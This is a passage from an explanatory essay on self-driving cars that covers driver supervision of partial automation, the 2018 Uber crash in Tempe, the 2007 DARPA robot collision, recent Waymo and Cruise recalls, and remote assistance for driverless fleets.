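None of these accounts gives the share of volunteers who stopped watching the road, or compares them with the same people driving themselves. Google also had other reasons to prefer a car with no driver. But even without a control group, the trial showed that a signed promise and a camera are not enough, because people who had agreed to watch the road fell asleep. The trial did not test how they would have behaved if the car had detected their closed eyes and sounded an alarm.

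### Owners on ordinary roads

Studies of people using cars already on sale have had more mixed results. AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* compared the same drivers with and without adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In one group, using both systems together raised the odds of doing something unrelated to driving by 50 percent, and the odds of doing a task that occupied the eyes or hands by 80 percent. Because odds differ from probability, an 80 percent increase in the odds would take a driver who was doing such a task in half of the moments sampled to about 64 percent.

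A second group, who had borrowed their cars for four weeks, showed no such increase. The drivers in the first group owned their cars and were used to the systems, so familiarity is a likely explanation, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a study of 20 volunteers in Massachusetts who drove either a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, which helps with steering. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They also took both hands off the wheel more often than when driving manually, while drivers using only adaptive cruise control did not. The sample was small, but the volunteers drove on ordinary roads and had time to form habits.

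The best evidence that drivers can supervise automation comes from an MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), which put cameras in 21 Teslas and recorded their owners' everyday driving. The owners used Autopilot, Tesla's older supervised system, for about 35 percent of their miles. The researchers examined nearly 19,000 times Autopilot stopped controlling the car, many of them in situations it could not handle, and found that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to respond. Decades of laboratory research on vigilance had led people to expect less alert drivers.

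A later MIT study by Morando and colleagues (2021) complicates the result. It examined 290 occasions when Tesla drivers took back control, and found that they had looked at the road less while Autopilot was on than after they took over. Both findings can be true, because someone can look away more often and still look up in time, particularly if they have learned which situations cause trouble. Autopilot in those years needed help often enough to give its owners regular practice. The earlier result is therefore evidence that people can supervise a system whose faults are frequent and familiar, but much weaker evidence that they can supervise one that goes months without a serious mistake.

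### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, which was designed to do all the driving on mapped routes. Uber had a safety driver in the driver's seat because the system was still in development. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

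The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the lane to the left |
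| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and they encountered them routinely.

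With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, to allow for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. The operator got no alert when that second began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without using its full permitted braking to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

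The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real chance of avoiding her was probably lower. But a test-track reconstruction by the British firm Thatcham Research also found that the standard car could stop in time or slow down a great deal.

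The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the force of the collision.

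About 19 minutes earlier, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator had taken control within three seconds. She could respond to a clear request, but when Herzberg was crossing the road she had to notice the danger without one, and the car's design depended on her doing so.

The safety driver in Tempe had completed at least three weeks of training, driven that route 73 times with the system on, and received an award for her performance. Google's experience with safety drivers had suggested that people can supervise a self-driving car if a company selects, trains and pays them to do it. The Tempe crash showed that this is not enough if nobody checks whether they are watching.

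Uber could have checked on its operators using the cameras that faced them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. Over the previous year, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars.

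The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which it traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

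This division is defensible, since watching a television show is a deliberate choice and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But the board also described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. If the lapse was typical, Uber should have designed for it. Instead, the company disabled Volvo's braking, held back its own, removed the second operator, and relied on the one who remained.

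Uber's changes after the crash support that reading. The company put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator in the driver's seat and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, ended the one-second delay, and stopped the software from discarding an object's previous positions. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

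### Which kinds of supervision work

Carmakers have since started using cameras to keep ordinary owners watching the road. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 supervised systems, including how well they monitored the driver and how they responded to inattention. It rated 11 poor, including those from Tesla and Ford, and only one, from Lexus, acceptable. The ratings were based on design rather than crashes, so a poor score does not prove that a system is dangerous. But they show that most makers had not yet built the kind of monitoring their argument depends on.

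Later that year, the institute reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. They soon learned to respond to the car's reminders before the warnings escalated. The reminders changed what drivers did, but the institute doubted that they made people more attentive. A driver can learn to touch the wheel on cue and go back to a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool, though it cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about what they see.

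In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot. Of 467 crashes it analysed, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers had been too weak for a system that allowed them to do so little. The inquiry did not count the crashes that drivers prevented, so it does not measure Autopilot's overall effect on safety.

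Eye-tracking cameras do not guarantee that drivers will respond in time either. The same month, NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise, which has such cameras, after two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate.

If supervised automation has an overall benefit, insurance data should show it. In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that supervised systems in Nissan and BMW cars prevented more crashes than features such as automatic emergency braking already did. The institute's president compared the supervised systems to power windows and heated seats. The studies covered older and simpler systems than Tesla's latest, and better software may produce a benefit. For now, the main argument for supervised automation is convenience.

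The evidence therefore supports the part of the Ford engineers' plan in which the car monitors the driver. Emergency braking can act when a driver is distracted, without reducing what the driver has to do beforehand. People can also take over an automated car when it warns them several seconds in advance and the situation is simple. This gives some support to level 3 systems, provided the systems can detect their own limits in time. Two trained people with live monitoring are a reasonable safeguard for test cars while the software is unproven.

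The evidence does not support relying on one person to notice a rare, unannounced mistake, whether that person is an owner who has promised to watch or a trained employee whom nobody checks. Better monitoring can reduce the danger, but better software may increase it for a while, as mistakes become too rare to keep the driver alert while still being too common for the car to drive alone. A carmaker can still develop a driverless car from a supervised one, but while someone still has to watch, it has to show that the driver and the system are safe together, not just that the software makes fewer errors.

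## Did the race test what public roads demand?

A driverless car has nobody aboard to correct its mistakes, so it has to handle whatever it encounters on its route. At Victorville, DARPA chose what the cars would encounter. According to the competitors themselves, the course had no pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights, hostile drivers or dense traffic.

The course had no pedestrians or cyclists, so nearly everything that moved on it was a vehicle. Boss's software assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane, which is reasonable for a car but doesn't help predict where someone stepping off a curb will go. It could also identify traffic by recent movement alone. But a person waiting to cross may stand still for a minute and then walk, and software can allow for that only if it has already recognised that this is a person.

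Traffic lights would have forced every team to rely on cameras to read them, as Google later did, because lidar can measure a signal's shape but can't tell which lamp is lit.

Traffic was also too thin to test how the cars would merge on a crowded road. Boss joined a road only after finding a long enough gap in every lane it had to cross. In rush hour, such a gap may not appear until another driver makes room, and people ask for room by edging forward or catching someone's eye. DARPA's traffic drivers were also professionals doing a job, so they had no reason to cut in front of a robot on the assumption that it would brake.

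The rest was still a real test. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, judged that the robots drove predictably and safely on the whole. The paper is a joint investigation by the two teams whose cars collided that afternoon, and it is the best evidence of how well the robots coped with one another because it draws on the data both cars recorded.

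### Seven encounters between robots

Fletcher and colleagues went through the webcast and the cars' logs and found seven collisions or near misses between robots.

| Time into the race | Robots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Little Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a stalled queue and met the other two coming towards it, one after the other. DARPA paused Skynet both times. |
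| 1 h 30 min | Little Ben, Knight Rider | DARPA paused Knight Rider in a lane that Little Ben was already moving into, then paused Little Ben just in time. |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path. Talos began an emergency stop, and DARPA paused both. |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Collision. Talos tried to squeeze past Caroline, which was creeping forward. |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both set off into a junction. Talos braked and swerved. |
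| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Collision. |
| 5 h 20 min | Little Ben, Talos | Talos turned left across the path of Little Ben, which had stopped and then set off again. |

The list shows that Caroline collided with Talos and retired shortly afterwards. The bump that DARPA called the first true accident of the day was therefore the second.

The six finishers drove between 320 and 360 miles in total, and the other five robots dropped out early. The robots had roughly one close encounter for every 50 or 60 miles they drove. DARPA's officials could pause the robots, which no one can do with traffic on a public road. They intervened by radio in three of the five near misses, although in one of those their own pause had helped to create the danger.

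Talos, MIT's car, took part in five of the seven. Some of that may be bad luck, but the way Talos judged junctions made such encounters likely. Before pulling out, it estimated how long an approaching vehicle would take to arrive:

t = d / v

Here *d* is the vehicle's distance and *v* its speed. As the vehicle slows to a halt, *v* falls to zero and *t* becomes infinite, so the software calculated that the vehicle would never arrive and allowed Talos to go. A human driver would expect a car that has just stopped at a junction to start again. Odin and Little Ben both started again while Talos was crossing in front of them.

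### The collision from inside Skynet

The best-documented encounter took place where the approach road turned into Main Circuit, an oval loop that every robot had to drive repeatedly. Skynet, Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, got there first, followed by its chase vehicle and then Talos.

Spectators saw Skynet pull out, stop, back up, creep forward and stop again in an empty junction. Its software worked out the edges of each lane by joining DARPA's map points with straight lines to make a polygon. The polygon matched the lane on a straight road but could leave out a good part of it on a sharp bend, and at this corner concrete barriers took up much of the space that remained. The planner rejected any path outside the polygon, so a small error in the car's position or in the outline of a barrier was enough to make the corner look impassable. Skynet braked each time that happened.

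The narrow polygon also kept the car close to the barriers, where some of its lasers and radars produced more false readings. Skynet's software matched sensor readings to objects by trying many possible assignments and estimating how likely each one was. At the corner it got one wrong and placed a nonexistent obstacle in the lane. The software deleted the obstacle after about two seconds, but the resulting restrictions on the car's path lasted a little longer, so the planner declared the lane blocked and started its recovery procedure.

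Skynet's recovery procedure, like Boss's, allowed more risk after each failure. The car first reversed to get a better angle, then tried the corner again, ignoring small obstacles. When the path again seemed blocked, the software dropped the lane limits, but the barriers still appeared to be in the way. To prevent an endless loop, the team had barred the car from reversing twice, so the software started a timer and waited.

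Talos was passing on the left when the readings shifted slightly and the path looked clear. Skynet drove forward.

Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside Skynet's lane polygon and not in front of it. By this stage Skynet had stopped using the polygon to limit its own path, but still used it to decide which other cars mattered. The lasers on Skynet's sides scanned vertically and could not measure speed, so it tracked Talos as a moving object only in the last second.

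### The collision from inside Talos

Talos should have been waiting in the queue. Because of a bug, its software had drawn the lane three metres too wide on the left, so the planner calculated that there was room to drive past Skynet's chase vehicle and up to the stop line.

Talos sorted everything into static obstacles and moving ones, without trying to recognise vehicles. It counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. MIT's engineers set the threshold that high because when a car drives past a parked van, it sees more of the van's side, and the visible part shifts as if the van were moving. With a lower threshold, Talos would have reported far more traffic that was not there.

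When DARPA visited in June 2007, the team was still trying to identify cars by their size and position in the lane. During one test the software briefly lost track of a waiting car, treated it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and sent Talos out of turn. After that the engineers stopped trying to recognise cars. They thought that other parts of the software had relied too heavily on labels that were sometimes wrong.

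Talos normally kept clear of the space in front of and behind a stopped vehicle, but not inside junctions. Its engineers had assumed that a stationary object there would be a signpost, a traffic island or an overhanging tree. Skynet was inside the junction and moving slowly, so Talos's software treated it as a group of fixed objects.

Talos checked for traffic from the left, found none, and planned a path between Skynet and the left edge of the lane. To line up with the road ahead, it then had to turn right, close in front of Skynet. Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still, but Skynet moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. If Skynet had been driving more than twice as fast, Talos would have registered it as a moving vehicle, predicted its path and yielded.

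| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Skynet begins to track Talos as a moving object |
| 0.55 | Talos's planner finds that Skynet has cut off all its safe paths, and orders an emergency stop |
| About 0.5 | Skynet loses track of Talos, now too close to sense properly, and assumes it is continuing as before |
| 0.4 | Talos is coasting; DARPA pauses it |
| 0 | The cars collide, with Talos moving at 1.5 metres per second |

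Skynet did not brake or steer. Talos's emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible while steering along its last safe path, which curved right, into Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues thought the planner should have relaxed the lane limits, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. The impact pushed Talos about 30 centimetres. Both cars had only scrapes and finished the race.

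### Bugs or hard problems

The investigators listed seven contributing factors. Four were in Talos's software: the bug that widened the lane, the inability to track slow objects, the failure to account for a stopped car starting to move, and a path tied too closely to the lane it was entering. The other three were in Skynet's: the phantom obstacles, the failure to allow for a car alongside it in the junction, and the polygon that made the lane too narrow.

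They wrote that these factors, apart from the widened lane, were "more than just bugs" and reflected hard trade-offs in perceiving the road and planning a path. They were judging their own cars, so they had some interest in calling the problems hard, but their argument about perception is convincing. Skynet's software acted on weak evidence of an obstacle and sometimes braked for nothing, while Talos's required strong evidence of movement and missed a moving car. Adjusting either would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

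The verdict is less persuasive for Skynet's lane polygon, because a few more map points at the corner, like those Stanford's team added by hand, would probably have fixed it.

Fletcher and colleagues also attribute the collision to an unlucky combination of assumptions in the two cars. But their list of encounters suggests that Talos's part was more than bad luck. An hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with Caroline for much the same reason. Its software treated a car that was creeping forward as a fixed obstacle.

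Recognising vehicles would have helped, but the technology of the time could not do it reliably. After the race, the investigators ran a vehicle detector on the images from Talos's cameras. It detected Skynet and the chase vehicle, but in only a fraction of the frames, and it also reported vehicles among the trees. Even a perfect detector would not have shown whether a stopped car was about to move.

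People answer that question partly by looking at the driver. During the first near miss, DARPA had paused Skynet in the wrong lane, and a chase driver had to get past it. Little Ben had got by without mounting the curb, but the chase driver drove up over it rather than pass close in front of Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues took this as a sign that people avoid the path of an occupied car even when it is standing still.

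DARPA told the teams afterwards that its traffic drivers had been unnerved because they couldn't make eye contact with the robots. They had watched the front wheels instead. This was sensible, but a wheel turns only after the software has chosen a path, while a glance or a nod can settle who goes first before either car moves. The investigators hoped that cars would one day transmit their planned movements to each other by radio, but acknowledged that this would not work with cars that lacked the equipment, or in war, where the other side would not cooperate.

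### Losing track of things on public roads

Software on public roads has continued to lose track of what it has already detected. In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's system discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions every time it reclassified her. Talos's early software had similarly lost its record of a waiting car when its sensors briefly stopped detecting the car. Uber's car had better sensors than most of the 2007 robots, but better sensors are of limited use if the software discards their data.

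In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and driving straight on in a lane meant for turning. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) describes both collisions as minor and attributes them to software that could misjudge how a towed vehicle would move. This was some progress from Talos, which had made no prediction about Skynet at all. But few vehicles face one way and travel another, and the software evidently could not predict well how one that did would move.

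The second car repeated the first one's mistake because both ran the same software. Thrun has argued that every car in a fleet can learn from one car's error. Until engineers correct the software, every car can also repeat the error.

Waymo had a similar problem with police officers directing traffic. In one case, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo's cars could fail to stay stopped after an officer's signal, so the company finished updating them on 6 November 2026 and filed a recall that month. A human driver knows that an order to wait still holds when a truck passes in front of the officer. Boss's designers had solved a simpler version of this problem at four-way stops, where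 a car kept its place in the queue even if it briefly disappeared from the data.

### Moving off at the wrong time

The most serious failure of this kind involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet underneath it, according to Quartz.

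In its recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and tried to move the car out of traffic. That is often right, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. Here, the only safe choice was to stay put. The woman had been in front of the car a moment earlier and had not got clear, which any driver would have taken as a reason not to move. DARPA's course had no pedestrians, so it could not have revealed this fault.

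Cruise at first withheld evidence of the dragging, The Drive reports, and California suspended its driverless service. According to a paper for the California State Assembly, the company has lost both its permit to run a service and its permit to test cars with no one in the driver's seat. It lost them partly because of how it treated the regulator, so the penalty does not measure how badly the software drove.

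Waymo's trouble with school buses also came from a rule meant to keep traffic moving. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed them not to block priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted the actions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way.

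Both rules are reasonable, and the rule about priority vehicles had caused no known trouble until Waymo changed a different part of the software.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known school bus incident on 22 September 2025, and the company knew of 12 citations by mid-November. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars that November, but the incidents continued. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

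The word "most" may make the update look worse than it was. Waymo replaced the faulty software after about two months of general use, and the inquiry opened almost a year later. If NHTSA counted incidents over that period, most could have come after the update even if the weekly rate had fallen sharply. But an update that removed the cause should have left very few incidents.

Sometimes the cars have waited too long instead. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop. The cars got through many of the junctions, but some waited a long time for confirmation from remote staff. DARPA's course had tested four-way stops thoroughly, but they were marked on the map, while in San Francisco the software had to recognise that the rules at a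 familiar junction had changed.

The engineers of 2007 faced the same choice between waiting and moving. DARPA penalised excess delay, so Boss, Skynet and Talos all had timers that triggered riskier manoeuvres when they were stuck. Talos would look for a way past a stationary vehicle after ten seconds. On public roads the right delay depends on why the car is waiting, so ten seconds is too long behind a parked van but far too short behind a school bus.

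### Road works and the freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Freeways have no crossings or four-way stops, so they are in some ways simpler than city streets on an ordinary day. Waymo had trouble there mainly with road works.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases that spring in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. One occurred in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the road works, had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

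DARPA's qualifying tests included blocked roads, but there the robot could detect that something was physically in its way. A row of cones can leave gaps wide enough for a car, so a driver has to know that the cones mean the lane is closed. A robot's sensors can detect every cone correctly, and its software can still plan a path between two of them.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and changed the software so that they recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote staff help more. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

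The changes were not enough. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day a Waymo car came up behind police holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, tried to overtake them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

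*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Waymo worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures for driverless freeway travel before the service opened. The car that tried to overtake the roadblock shows how hard it is to write such procedures into software. Most of its rules treat a police car driving slowly ahead like any other slow car, which it would usually pass.

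On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department was mainly concerned about the people working in the closed lanes. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

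Waymo filed a recall for the closed lanes on 19 November, together with the one for police signals. Rivers puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but with so few incidents, that may be partly luck. A car that enters a work zone at speed could kill someone the first time it encounters a person on foot there. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways.

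### How much of the gap has closed

Waymo's engineers could fairly reply that most of what DARPA left out is now routine. The California State Assembly paper reports that the company's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers aboard. Much of that driving was in San Francisco and Los Angeles, among pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and heavy traffic. No robot of 2007 could have handled ordinary driving there. The cars still make mistakes around pedestrians, and federal investigators are looking into a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. But measuring how often the cars hit people requires crash statistics rather than a single case.

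Much of the progress in recognition since the race has come from software that learns from examples. Talos could not tell a car from a concrete barrier unless the car was moving at 7 mph. Even the recall reports show how far recognition has come since then. In the school bus cases, Waymo's cars had usually recognised the bus and begun to stop. In the collision at the junction, the car had been following an officer's directions. Both failures came later, when the software had to decide how long the instruction applied.

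Engineers can also prepare for rare events before they happen. Waymo created artificial scenarios before it opened freeway rides, varying its own car's behaviour, that of other road users and the conditions, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. MIT and Cornell had no comparable way to test thousands of versions of an encounter between their cars. Such testing still depends on someone thinking of the right kind of scenario, and the freeway incidents suggest that Waymo's included too few badly marked closures or rolling roadblocks.

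Failures are also rare compared with the number of trips through construction zones. Waymo told Fox Business in May that its cars passed through such zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). At that rate, they would have made about 400,000 passes between 1 October and 9 November, so the 11 reported incidents work out to about one in 36,000 passes.

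That figure understates the risk on freeways, because all 11 incidents happened there and most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets. The average also doesn't show how the failures cluster. Of the 13 cases in the spring, 12 happened on two days. When the software misreads a closure, one car after another can make the same mistake until someone at the company notices and keeps the rest away. Human drivers make mistakes at road works too, but seven of them are unlikely to make the same one at the same place on the same day. A small average risk is little comfort to a crew working behind the cones if several cars may come through in one night.

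Limiting the operating domain is the quickest way to deal with such failures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026 and then drove into the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. In November it similarly stopped using freeways. These measures protect people immediately, and a taxi firm with human drivers could hardly impose them on every driver overnight. But they don't make the software better at recognising a flood or a closed lane.

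A company can also control only where and when its cars drive. It can avoid freeways, but it can't rule out a towed truck, a dead traffic light or an officer in the road, because any of these can appear on a mapped street in good weather. DARPA had more control because it closed the base to everyone else, chose the other drivers and could stop the whole course by radio.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can electronically order driverless car companies to keep their cars out of an area and remove any already inside, according to Sierra Daily News. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and police can cite them for their cars' traffic violations. An electronic order states explicitly what a human driver would work out from the scene of a fire or flood, much as Fletcher and colleagues hoped radio messages would do between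 cars. But it helps only if an official has had time to send it, so the cars still need to recognize the raised hand of an officer who steps into a junction to stop traffic.

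## The people behind driverless cars

Every car in the 2007 race had an empty driver's seat, but a DARPA driver followed close behind each one and could stop it by radio. Waymo's cars have no chase vehicle, but they can send questions to staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Nobody steers the car in either case. What happens when nobody responds mostly determines how much such a car depends on people.

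### The chase crews of 2007

A chase driver could send a robot two commands. "Pause" stopped the robot until an official released it. "Disable" shut off the engine, and the team then had to recover the vehicle. According to DARPA, staff in a command centre tracked every robot on the course and could stop them all at once.

The officials also directed traffic at times. When Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met XAV-250 coming the other way, DARPA paused both robots, let XAV-250 drive past and then released Skynet. Skynet could not get back into its own lane, so it pulled over and waited. Little Ben then came round the same corner, and the officials again stopped both robots and sent Little Ben through. The officials had to decide which robot went first because the robots had no way to coordinate with each other.

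Half an hour later, DARPA helped create a danger by pausing Knight Rider in the right-hand lane so that Little Ben, a faster robot catching up from behind, could pass on the left. Fletcher and colleagues explain that Little Ben's software had no procedure for changing lanes at the start of a two-lane road when a stopped car was in the lane it needed to enter. Little Ben began to merge into Knight Rider, and officials paused it just in time. Anyone who intervenes from outside has to predict how the software will respond, and DARPA's staff predicted wrongly in this case.

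The teams also handled their cars between missions, when each robot returned to the finishing area and its team could reposition it for the next one. According to Urmson and colleagues, three of the finishers needed some human intervention to complete the course: the cars from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. After the Cornell and MIT cars collided, people had to separate them. Counting only the chase drivers, the race used at least one person per car, as an ordinary taxi does.

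### How a car asks for help

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless car while the car keeps control of steering and braking. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The software cannot determine which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends that question to a remote worker. It keeps assessing the scene, and often the scene changes or the software resolves the question before anyone replies.

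The worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind both to see how the situation arose. The worker can answer a yes-or-no question, mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. For example, Waymo's cars normally keep off private driveways, but a worker's guidance can help one use a driveway to make room for a truck on a blocked street.

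The software then decides whether to follow the advice. In one case Waymo filmed, the car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and went ahead once the road was clear. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stays where it is and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

Companies published much more about this work in 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven of them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company, is the first of the published replies. In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that the software sends a worker a request even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. The average answer takes "a matter of seconds", and the worker then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet. Some requests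 have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

The situations in which driverless cars request remote help change as the software improves. Motional, which develops driverless taxis, told Markey that unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, because its cars have become better at changing lanes to avoid them. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether Motional's cars request help less often than before.

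All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles do not need an answer to stay safe. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars usually stop, or slow to a crawl, before requesting help. A Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over.

### Advice the car cannot check

The companies also assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry, disputes this with an NTSB case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

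The safeguard works when the software has detected a cyclist and can reject a path that would hit them. But a car often asks for help because its software cannot interpret what the sensors have detected, and then it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. If a worker wrongly tells the car that a stopped school bus is not loading children, the software may accept the answer because the road ahead looks clear.

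Waymo (2026) has since described a separate onboard safety system that checks every planned path against the laws of physics and traffic. It should catch a suggestion that would cause a collision. It is unlikely to catch every breach of traffic law, because whether a car may pass a bus depends on what the bus is doing, and that may be what the software requested help with.

In a sudden emergency, a driverless car has no time to ask people for help. Mathews (2024), in Fortune's *In a single night*, describes Cruise's control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, on the night of the 2023 crash. Workers there received a three-second video within moments of the impact, but by then the car had already begun to pull over with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff did not learn that the car had dragged her until early the next morning, when the full recording had reached the company's servers.

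Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a worker has confirmed the collision. The company aims to alert its staff in about a tenth of a second, but people need longer than that just to understand what they are seeing. If the software cannot reliably identify what the car has hit, it would be safer for the car to stay put until someone has looked, at least on a city street where stopping is not very dangerous.

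### Where advice ends and remote driving begins

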